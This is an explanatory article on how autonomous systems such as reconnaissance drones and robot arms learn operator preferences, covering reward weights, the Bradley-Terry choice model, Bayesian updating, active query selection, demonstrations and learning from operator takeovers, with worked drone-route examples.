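# Learning Operator Preferences for Autonomous Systems in Human-Autonomy Teams

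## What does it mean to learn an operator's preferences?

Learning an operator's preferences means estimating how a person wants an autonomous system, such as a drone, ground robot or car, to carry out a task, and then fitting the system's behaviour to that estimate. The estimate is based on what the person chooses, says or does. People often agree on the goal but differ over how to reach it. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, notes that physical tasks such as assembly tend to have an objective end point, but that differences over how to get there can change how efficiently a person and a robot work together.

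### Operators and teams

An operator is a person who directs, supervises or works beside an autonomous system during a task. Some operators steer a vehicle by remote control, while others mostly watch and step in now and then. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) gives the lead role to the operator, who sets the high-level objectives, makes the decisions at critical moments, monitors the machine, overrides it when it goes wrong and stays accountable for the result.

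A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Some researchers define it more narrowly. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, also requires that the machine have a unique role and a significant degree of agency. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, list five requirements: the machine has agency, it communicates, its messages let the human understand what it is about to do, the two share an understanding of the task and of each other's strengths, and each depends on the other's work. They distinguish autonomy from automation, which does a narrow job under conditions its programmers foresaw. Many experimental systems that learn preferences would not meet the stricter definitions, since they only recommend an action that the person may ignore.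 The broader definition is enough here because preferences matter as soon as one side's choices affect the other.

### A drone with two routes

Suppose a reconnaissance drone has to photograph a bridge. The fast route crosses open ground and has a time cost of 1 and an exposure cost of 3, where exposure means the danger that somebody sees the drone and fires on it. The slow route follows a wooded valley and has a time cost of 3 and an exposure cost of 1. To choose, the drone's software needs a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour and that the system tries to maximise:

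reward = −(w × exposure + (1 − w) × time)

The minus sign is there because the operator wants less exposure and less time. The number w, between 0 and 1, is the operator's weight on exposure, and 1 − w is the weight on time. These reward weights set how much each consideration counts.

| Route | Time cost | Exposure cost | Reward | If w = 0.2 | If w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 3 | −(1 + 2w) | −1.4 | −2.6 |
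| Slow | 3 | 1 | −(3 − 2w) | −2.6 | −1.4 |

The two routes have equal reward at w = 0.5. The fast route has the higher reward when w is lower, and the slow route does when w is higher. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation, and the drone's policy is to take the route with the higher reward. In a more complex task, the policy would also cover what to do in fog or when the battery runs low.

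One number is enough for two considerations because doubling both weights would double every score and leave the ranking unchanged. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) explains more generally that only the proportions among the weights matter, so a reward function with n terms has n − 1 free numbers. It also describes how a designer can choose the terms, starting with what people ask of a car, such as avoiding traffic or driving smoothly, and asking why until the answers reach basic objectives such as saving time or sparing passengers discomfort. The designer then looks for a measurable stand-in for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds. The weights can only express preferences about what those measurements capture. If an operator avoids the valley because the route passes over a village, and the reward function has no term for villages, that operator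 will look like someone who cares little about exposure.

The drone example is invented, but Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran experiments on a task with nearly the same structure. A simulated soldier and a drone search 40 sites in a town for gunmen. At each site the drone reports the chance of a threat, and the system recommends either sending in an armoured robot first, which takes about 15 seconds, or walking straight in, in which case the soldier loses 5 points of health if a gunman is there. The reward is minus a weighted sum of health lost and time lost, with weights that add up to 1. The human and the robot have different weights. Bhat and Shi assume there is no single true reward function, so either set of weights may be a sensible way to run the mission.

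### Preferences, orders, rules and facts

The order "Photograph the bridge" fixes what the drone must do but does not specify w. *Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks* (Hayes and Marge, 2020) gives a case from the US Army Research Laboratory in which users could give the same instruction but want different things. A robot told to survey a building and send pictures could take one wide image per room, which suits a user in a hurry, or several from different angles, which suits a user who wants to study the scene before deciding.

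Unlike a preference, a safety rule removes options regardless of how much time they would save. If the fast route passes over a hospital and the rules forbid flying there, the drone takes the slow route even for an operator with w = 0.1. *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru et al., 2019) applies this distinction to warehouse robots. Mandatory constraints, such as safety regulations, stay fixed. Every other traffic rule that a user draws on the map gets a weight, which represents how much time a violation must save to be acceptable.

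Facts about the world are the easiest to confuse with preferences. The exposure cost of 3 is a factual estimate and can be wrong. Suppose an operator with w = 0.4 knows of a gun position beside the fast route and puts its exposure cost at 5. The fast route then scores −2.6 and the slow one −2.2, so the operator sends the drone through the valley. The software still uses 3, which would give the fast route −1.8, so the operator's choice fits its estimate only if w is above 0.5. It would then fly too cautiously on every later mission, because it attributed the choice to the operator's caution rather than to the gun.

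*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a search-and-rescue scenario that involves both elements. An operator driving a ground robot meets debris, inspects its size and structure through the camera, judges it dangerous, and then puts stability ahead of speed. The log of joystick movements contains only the joint result of a factual judgement (the debris is dangerous) and a preference (stability over speed). *PATH* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for remotely driven off-road vehicles, is designed to keep the two apart. A neural network estimates terrain costs without ever receiving the operator's preference as an input, and the software applies the preference afterwards, when it combines several candidate cost maps into one. The separation is probably incomplete, because the network learns its costs from routes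 that people drove, so the maps must already reflect some of the drivers' caution.

### Why designers cannot write the weight down

Operators have different preferences, and a team can perform worse when its robot misjudges them. Wilde and colleagues asked 31 people to write traffic rules for a robot in the same industrial facility, and the number of rules ranged from 10 to 38. Meng and colleagues found that some off-road drivers favoured short, fast paths while others drove slowly with more clearance, so a route that an algorithm ranks as optimal may be unacceptable to a cautious driver. An experiment in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) paired risk-seeking and risk-averse people with a robot that modelled their attitude to risk either correctly or incorrectly. Teams with the incorrect model earned less reward and completed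 fewer tasks, both in simulation and with human participants.

The right trade-off also depends on the mission. If thick fog cuts the fast route's exposure cost from 3 to 1, even the cautious operator with w = 0.8 should take it, because it now scores −1 against the slower route's −1.4. The operator's preferences haven't changed. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) argues that much of what looks like a change in preference is a change in context. For example, a person who values safety doesn't mind how close a kitchen robot passes to a cold stove, but cares a great deal once the stove is hot. The paper therefore models the effect of context separately from the preference itself. In tests with simulated users, this approach needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the methods it was compared with.

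Whether to record the change as one in the person or in the situation is partly the designer's choice. Suppose a wounded soldier is waiting for the pictures, so each minute matters twice as much. An operator with w = 0.6 now prefers the fast route. A designer can record that by doubling the penalty for time or by lowering w to about 0.43, and both rank the routes the same way. The choice matters on the next mission, when nobody is waiting, because the doubled penalty ends with the emergency but a lowered w would carry over and be wrong. Some preferences do change, though. Lyons and colleagues object that most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour treat a person's preferences as static, an assumption that fails in dynamic missions.

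Asking operators to state their preferences as numerical weights works poorly. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) observes that users struggle to express weights and instead judge a robot by how close its behaviour comes to what they consider best. They also misjudge how their own requests will affect the robot's performance. In the warehouse study, the software first showed people paths that obeyed all their rules, then offered alternatives that broke some rules and saved time. Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative, and on average they took the alternative in 44% of the choices. The revised rules improved the robot's task performance by 14%. Most participants were engineering students or staff at one university, so unfamiliarity with technology is unlikely to explain their misjudgments.

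Specialists do no better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published systems that learn to drive from rewards. Researchers described how they had designed the rewards for eight publications, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car's behaviour satisfied them.

A rough self-description is much easier to give than a weight. Meng and colleagues place each driver on a scale from −1 (fast) to 1 (cautious) with a questionnaire, and Bhat and Shi had participants move a slider between saving health and saving time before each mission. A rough answer may also be good enough. The drone flies down the valley for every w above 0.5, so mistaking 0.6 for 0.9 does no harm until a mission offers routes that those two weights would rank differently.

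### How an operator differs from a labeller

Companies also use many of the methods for learning preferences to train AI models in general. They pay people to mark the better of two outputs, which Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, calls the standard technique for aligning large models with human preferences. The labeller's only job is to judge finished behaviour from outside.

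An operator has another job to do besides expressing preferences. Hayes and Marge describe people who must make quick decisions while their surroundings keep changing. A robot that needs instruction at every step adds to their burden, and one that acts entirely alone becomes hard to predict. The machine also keeps running while the operator decides. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) treats human and machine as running separate decision loops, possibly at very different speeds, and locates many team failures at the points where the loops meet. Unlike a labeller comparing pairs of videos, an operator may be harmed by their own mistakes, as when a soldier misjudges a doorway and is shot. Laboratory studies reproduce these conditions only weakly. Bhat and Shi's participants were 54 university students who risked only points, and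 the mission clock stopped whenever they rated their trust in the system, so they gave those ratings without time pressure.

Authority is also divided among the operator, the organisation and the machine. Lyons and colleagues note that a team inherits its objectives and limits from its organisation, so an operator's w is legitimate only within the bounds the organisation sets. Control can also pass back and forth between person and machine during the task. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models this handover mathematically and includes a term for the human's propensity to override. When the machine performs badly, an alert operator steps in early, while a tired or trusting one lets it continue. Two operators with the same w can therefore have quite different intervention records, as can one operator at the start and end of a shift.

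Finally, the operator reacts to the system that is learning. After a few good recommendations, a person may stop checking them. Bhat and Shi account for this by assuming that people accept a recommendation outright with a probability equal to their current trust, and weigh health against time only when they do not. Under this assumption, an accepted recommendation is weak evidence about w, and becomes weaker as trust rises. A labeller's answers do not have this problem, because the labeller is not deciding whether to depend on the machine.

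### Channels of feedback

Researchers have catalogued the signals in several ways. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, lists six explicit types and describes the list as incomplete. Five channels matter most for operators.

- In a comparison, the operator sees two behaviours, such as the two routes on a map, and picks the better one.
- In a demonstration, the operator flies the route personally and the system treats the flight as an example of what good behaviour looks like.
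- In a takeover, the operator seizes control for a time, for instance when the drone turns towards open ground.
- With a live rating, the operator scores the behaviour while it is happening.
- With language, the operator states the wish in words, such as "stay under the trees unless we're late".

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that nearly all such signals can be treated as choices among options, where the person tends to choose what scores well on his or her own reward function. Switching a robot off counts too, because the person could have left it running. (The next section covers the mathematics of turning choices into weights.) In a comparison the system knows exactly what the operator turned down, but in a demonstration or a takeover it has to guess what the alternatives were, and a bad guess produces a bad estimate of the weights.

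The channels also demand different amounts of effort from the operator. Bıyık reports that choosing between two behaviours is often easier than demonstrating one, but each choice carries little information, so the system needs many of them, and the person has to watch both behaviours through each time. Giving feedback in language requires watching only one behaviour, and in Bıyık's work it made learning almost twice as fast in elapsed time. However, the language has to be translated into a form the robot can use. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), 24 people described how a robot should trade off route length, speed and distance from people, and language models converted the descriptions into rules and weights. The participants judged the rules and the explanations of the weights without seeing a robot act on them.

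### Workload, trust and trust calibration

Workload is the demand a task places on an operator relative to what that operator can handle. It is usually measured with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Teaching a machine adds to workload at first and may reduce it later, if the machine then needs less correction. Meng and colleagues found that drivers' scores fell from 34.7 to 22.2 when the software recommended routes and speeds fitted to their preferences. The study compared these recommendations only with no recommendations, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from fitting them to the driver.

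Trust is an operator's willingness to depend on the system and accept being vulnerable if it fails. Reliance is actually depending on it. An operator with no time to check may rely on a drone he or she distrusts, and an operator who trusts the drone may still fly by hand for practice. Bhat and Shi therefore measured trust and reliance separately, asking people to rate their trust on a slider after every site and counting how often they followed the advice. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experiments and found that only performance had been studied more than trust.

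An operator's trust should match what the system can do, and this match is called trust calibration. If the drone estimates exposure well by day and badly at night, a well-calibrated operator accepts its route at noon and checks it after dark.

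## How does a system infer preferences from an operator's choices?

When an operator sends the drone down the valley, the choice suggests that avoiding 2 units of exposure was worth 2 units of time. It doesn't show how strongly the operator felt, and it could have been a mistake. The standard method handles both problems by working out how probable the choice would have been under each possible set of reward weights, and then favouring the weights that make it most probable.

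### From rewards to probabilities

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is the exponential of a reward R, this becomes

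P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

The chance of choosing A depends only on the difference in reward between the options. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

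For the drone, the slow route's reward minus the fast route's is −(3 − 2w) + (1 + 2w), or 4w − 2. The probability that an operator picks the slow route is therefore 0.23 if w = 0.2, 0.50 if w = 0.5, and 0.77 if w = 0.8.

Doubling both weights doesn't change the ranking of the routes, but it does change these probabilities because it doubles the difference in reward. Designers often write the scale as a separate number, β, that multiplies the rewards and represents how consistently a person chooses. With β = 5, the operator with w = 0.8 picks the slow route 99.8% of the time. With β = 0, everyone chooses at random, so the system can't learn anything about preferences from the choices. The drone calculations below use β = 1.

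### Fitting a reward function to many choices

A designer can search for the reward function that best predicts a record of the operator's choices. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log P(the choice the operator made) over all the choices. If the operator picks the slow route once, the loss is 1.46 for w = 0.2, 0.69 for w = 0.5 and 0.26 for w = 0.8. If the operator faces the same pair ten times and picks the slow route seven times, the loss is smallest at w = 0.71, where the formula gives a 70% chance of the slow route.

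Christiano and colleagues applied this to a neural network instead of a single weight. People compared clips of behaviour one or two seconds long, and the network learned to predict a reward for each moment so that the clips people preferred had higher totals. A second network then learned to choose actions that maximised the predicted reward. In the simulated robotics tasks, the system learned from 700 human comparisons without access to the true reward. Researchers still use the same formula and loss, for example in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026).

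Fitting works badly when the operator has made few choices. After a single choice of the slow route, the best-fitting value is w = 1, which describes an operator who doesn't care about time at all.

### Updating the weights after each answer

A Bayesian method avoids this by keeping a probability for every candidate weight instead of one best guess. It starts from a prior, multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that an operator with that weight would have given the observed answer, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the operator picks the slow route.

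| w | Prior | Chance of picking the slow route | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The mean of w rises from 0.50 to 0.61. If the operator chose the slow route again, the probabilities would become 0.06, 0.28 and 0.66, and the mean would rise to 0.68. If the operator chose the fast route the second time, the probabilities would become 0.29, 0.41 and 0.29. The middle one would be the highest because an operator who finds the two routes about equally good is the most likely to choose a different one each time.

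Real systems have several weights that can take any value, so they run the same calculation on a large sample of candidate weight sets. This takes more computation than fitting a single reward function, but it also shows how uncertain the estimate is, and the system needs that uncertainty to choose its next question.

### Choosing which question to ask

A comparison between two behaviours yields at most 1 bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. The answer to the drone question yields only about 0.15 bits, reducing the uncertainty over the three weights from 1.58 bits to 1.44. Active querying means choosing the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most.

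One early method, volume removal, picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights. In practice, it looks for a pair of behaviours where the system predicts that either answer is equally likely. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can produce questions people can't reliably answer. If a person's preferred speed for a robot could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the method asks whether they would like 4.9 or 5.1. Either answer would halve the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. The paper also proved that a pair of identical behaviours gets the best possible score, since the answer is perfectly unpredictable. The method had worked in practice only because computers search for the best question imperfectly and usually settle on another one.

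Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the operator's weights

The second term is high when the operator would find the choice hard, so the formula avoids near-ties without an extra rule. The table shows both methods applied to three questions about the drone, with the same equal prior. The third question is between a fast route with a time cost of 1 and an exposure cost of 7, and a slow route with these costs swapped.

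| Question | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical routes | 0.50 | 0 |
| The original routes | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| The more extreme routes | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Volume removal scores all three the same because the system assigns each answer a 50% probability in every case. The extreme pair is worth nearly four times as much as the original because operators with w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 would almost always answer it differently.

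Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on 15 people in simulated driving and throwing tasks and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those answers. Bıyık later estimated the improvement in data efficiency over earlier methods at about tenfold.

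These questions are easy in that one option should clearly score higher for the person answering, but they may still be hard to take in. In another experiment by the same group, which used volume removal, one participant complained that comparisons were tricky to interpret and wanted the system to point out, for example, which path avoided collisions better. The system also took about 45 seconds to generate each question. On a live mission, the most informative pair may include a route that no sensible commander would fly, so the operator has to judge it from a map or a simulation.

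*Asking Easy Questions* makes questions less demanding in two ways. It adds an "About Equal" answer, which reduced wrong answers from simulated users. It also assigns each question a burden, such as the time it takes to answer, and the system stops asking when no question is worth its burden. This rule depends on how well the designer estimates the burden, which for an operator could change from minute to minute.

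Simpler ways of choosing questions don't always help. Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on the same answers and asked about the clips on which the networks disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

### Starting from a demonstration

Comparisons are a slow way to learn roughly what an operator wants. If the operator first flies the mission by hand, the system can treat the route flown as one chosen over all the other possible routes, and update the weights in the same way as before. It then uses the result as the prior for the comparisons.

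Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, tested combining demonstrations with comparisons. In simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparisons produced as accurate an estimate as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 with a robot arm. They also proved that if the system chooses its questions by information gain, collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. This is because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the system can choose better questions once it has some idea of what the person wants.

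Demonstrations can also mislead. In the robot-arm simulation, three demonstrations worked less well than one because good demonstrations were hard to give, and the poor ones made the system confident in the wrong weights. The paper also cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, so even a skilled driver's demonstrations would not match what that driver wants from the car. Bıyık and colleagues reduced the influence of demonstrations by setting β to 0.02 for them, while β for comparisons was implicitly 1.

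They then had 15 people train a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People preferred the second method and thought the robot it produced did the task better. The robots trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal. Some had learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that when it stood closer than in training, avoiding it outweighed approaching the goal. But people didn't find the second method easier to use, even though many had struggled to steer the arm.

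### When several reward functions fit the same answers

More answers don't always help, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same choices. This is called underspecification. Suppose every valley route in the drone's area passes over a village, and the reward function now has a separate weight for that. Consider two operators:

- The first has weights of 0.2 on exposure, 0.8 on time and 0 on villages.
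- The second has weights of 0.8 on exposure, 0.2 on time and 2.4 on villages.

For both operators, the slow route scores 1.2 less than the fast one, so each picks the slow route 23% of the time. The system could not distinguish the operators even with a thousand answers about these two routes. On a mission where the valley is empty, though, the first operator still picks the slow route 23% of the time, while the second picks it 77% of the time. To distinguish them, the system has to ask about two valley routes, only one of which crosses a village.

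Some ambiguities remain whatever the system asks the operator. If a designer adds the same constant to the reward at every moment, two clips of equal length gain the same amount and the predicted choices don't change. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the learned rewards to have an average of zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why the constant can matter. A robot that loses 1 point for each step before it reaches a goal hurries, while one that gains 1 point per step avoids the goal for as long as it can. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish these two reward functions.

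Mixing several people's answers creates another ambiguity. If operators with w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 take turns at one console and the system doesn't know who is answering, together they pick the slow route half the time, as one operator with w = 0.5 would. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot recover such a mixture from finite data, and that the system would need rankings of at least three options.

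Demonstrations can be ambiguous about what a person cares about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop, or they care but weren't paying attention to it. The paper's model of demonstrations multiplies each feature's weight (how much the person cares about it) by the attention the person paid to it. The product is zero if either number is zero, so the demonstrations cannot show whether the person lacked the preference or the attention.

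Merker and colleagues identify features that people may have neglected in their demonstrations by checking which ones vary widely, since a feature people attend to takes similar values every time. The software compares each feature's variation with simulations in which a robot either pursues or ignores that feature, then asks for new demonstrations that address the features people may have neglected. In a test with 12 people, the robot's reward improved only when the request named the neglected feature. The differences were small. On a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible scores, naming the feature raised the reward by 0.021, while asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018 and first showing people what the robot had learned lowered it by 0.016.

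### Asking Smarter Questions

That method requires people to give more demonstrations of a task they have already found difficult. In a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same team (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The paper begins with the same diagnosis and uses it in two ways.

The first is an informed prior. For features that the demonstrations covered well, the system keeps the weights it has learned. For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally likely. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task, it assumes weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so selecting pairs by information gain automatically favors pairs that differ in those features. The second is an explanation before the questions, in which the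 system tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it. The system then counts the answers as evidence about that feature alone.

In simulation, the informed prior produced rewards 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

The user study had 12 participants, each of whom tried all four combinations of prior (standard or informed) and instructions (with or without an explanation). The robot had to carry a mug of coffee while keeping it upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. Participants did two tasks in each combination, one where the starting demonstrations had neglected the laptop and one where they had neglected the person. For each task, participants answered ten comparisons, each between two simulated movements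 that they watched side by side and could replay.

Both the informed prior and the explanation significantly improved the reward the robot learned. Each helped by about the same amount on its own, and the two together helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Only the explanation reduced workload, as the NASA-TLX scores (out of 100) show:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
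| Standard prior | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 17.2 |

A system can learn more from ten answers without making the questions harder to answer, and a one-sentence explanation of what to look for makes them easier to answer. Participants also found the questions easier to understand with an explanation, but did not significantly prefer the versions that had one. Some liked being told where to look, while one wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature and another preferred to balance all the features themselves.

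Their complaint points to a weakness seen in simulations with one neglected feature, where the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. If the answers concern only the distance to the person, the system can't learn how much of that distance is worth giving up to keep the mug upright. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the system learns, but they have not tested this.

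The study shows less about operators than its effect sizes suggest. The researchers gave participants four objectives to work towards, so the results measure how well the system recovered a known goal, not how well it learned a person's own preferences. A simulated person gave the starting demonstrations, and the system received the correct diagnosis of what was missing. In practice the diagnosis can be wrong, and in the simulations, mistaking a well-taught feature for a neglected one threw away useful information. Participants also had no other tasks, whereas operators watching for gunmen may not be able to concentrate on one feature when the software prompts them to.

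Merker and colleagues compared these workload scores with those of the 12 people who had given extra demonstrations in the earlier study. Comparisons scored far lower than demonstrations on physical demand (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant. The difference in physical demand would probably be smaller for someone who already flies a drone with a joystick.

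### Do the assumptions hold?

The Bayesian update assumes that preferences are fixed, so it gives an answer from last month the same weight as one from today. If an operator picks the slow route ten times and then starts to prefer the fast one, it takes ten fast choices before the system again assigns equal probability to w = 0.2 and w = 0.8. A designer can give old answers less weight, but the system then loses information about stable preferences too. Bıyık describes a different approach, in which each question continues from the situation the person's last choice led to, so the system can learn how preferences change along the way.

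Even at a single moment, a person's choices may not fit any reward function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute dominates each comparison. An operator comparing three routes might choose between the first and second based on exposure, the second and third based on time, and the third and first based on battery use. The Bradley-Terry model must treat at least one of these choices as a mistake.

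The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in reward, so mistakes become extremely rare when one option is much better. But people can press the wrong button even then. Suppose an operator with w = 0.8 accidentally picks the fast route from the more extreme pair. Starting from equal probabilities, the system would cut the probability of the correct weight from 0.33 to 0.02. Christiano and colleagues guard against this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which here would leave the probability at 0.05. A slip does the most damage on the most informative questions, so this protection matters more for a system that asks few questions. A fixed 10% is still crude, since a tired or overloaded operator presumably slips more often. Trust can also distort answers, for instance when an operator accepts whatever the system recommends.

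Some departures from the formula are systematic. Knox and colleagues question the assumption that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum because only the second contains any damage, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible from the starting point.

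Fifty people learned what each event cost, then made 1,812 comparisons of a delivery van's movements. On these comparisons, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret model did better, but neither predicted individual answers well, partly because participants could answer "same", and no model can achieve a loss below 0.69 on that answer. With enough data, both models led to near-optimal behaviour, but with little data the regret model did so more often.

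The two models agree when both options start from the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Comparing complete routes to the bridge therefore largely avoids the problem that arises with short clips from the middle of a flight. Designers can also try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training people to follow a particular model brought their answers closer to it. Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

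A neural network like the one Christiano and colleagues trained can do without hand-picked features, but methods that learn feature weights start from a given list, and a feature on that list may measure the wrong thing. In a kitchen demonstration for *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot arm carried a knife past a stove, and the software measured the arm's distance from the centre of the cooktop. Because the stove was large, the arm could pass close to its edge and still be far from the centre. Better questions would only have made the system more certain about how much weight to give that flawed measurement.

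An operator's choices can look careless when the reward function omits a feature the operator cares about. For example, if the function has no term for villages and only some valley routes cross one, an operator who avoids villages will accept one valley route and reject another with the same travel time and exposure. The software can only treat this inconsistency as error, so it estimates an intermediate w or a low β. Asking more questions about time and exposure will not reveal that villages are the reason.

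## What can a system learn when the operator takes over?

Suppose the drone heads for the open ground. The operator takes the controls, turns the drone into the valley and then hands control back. The takeover shows which action the operator rejected, which one they chose instead, and when they stepped in. The rejected action and its replacement form a comparison, much like the answer to a query, but the operator provides it without being asked. A live rating at the same moment would have shown that the operator disliked something, but not what to do instead.

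The system can also learn from the timing of a takeover. If the operator turns the drone away 200 metres before the open ground, they probably object to the route. If they let it fly halfway across before turning it back, they may have accepted the risk but lost patience when the crossing took too long.

### Early methods

*HG-DAgger* (2018) let a person decide when to take over and trained the robot to copy what the person did after taking over. The robot learned nothing from the actions the person rejected or from the long stretches when the person left it alone.

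Expert Intervention Learning (2020) also uses the periods when the person doesn't take over. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), a Porsche driver study, explains that the method counts every state without a takeover as good. Bad states begin shortly before a takeover and end shortly before the person gives control back. *RLIF* (2023) penalises the robot for actions that lead to a takeover and doesn't need the person's own actions to be good. People can often see that a robot is going wrong even when they couldn't do the task any better themselves.

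### Why operators step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model a takeover as a decision that weighs benefit against effort:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the operator's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

The value of an action is the total reward that should follow from it, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84%). The value of the robot's action is an expectation because the operator must decide before seeing what the robot does. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a mistake would do more harm.

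For the drone, suppose the operator expects it to take the fast route, and taking over means sending it through the valley. The benefit is then 4w − 2, as before. With c = 1 and three equally likely weights, the formula gives:

| w | Benefit of taking over | Chance of a takeover | Probability of w after a takeover | Probability of w after no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
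| 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

A takeover is stronger evidence here than an answer to a query. Taking over requires effort, so operators who don't care much will rarely do it. When the operator only picked the slow route in a comparison, the probability of w = 0.8 rose to just 0.51.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on 10 people who supervised a robot arm as it tried to fit a block through a hole. Participants intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model was better at predicting when they would intervene than either a neural network without the formula or a baseline that always predicted no takeover.

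The formula depends only on the present moment, but people seem to judge a longer stretch of behaviour. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks. Just before a takeover, the robot's actions were, on average, about as good as at other times, but its recent progress had stalled or gone backwards. The team built a simulated supervisor that becomes more likely to step in when progress over a set number of steps falls below a threshold. Tests with this simulated supervisor ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people did.

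When an operator takes over, the system has to determine which of its actions led to the takeover. If a drone circles over the same trees for 20 seconds before the operator intervenes, the last second of circling was no worse than the rest. A system that penalises only the final action learns very little about what the operator objected to.

The timing is also imprecise. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 10 metres per second to travel 33 metres. These operators only had to mark a recording, so someone who also has to notice the problem during other work and reach for the controls would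 presumably be less consistent.

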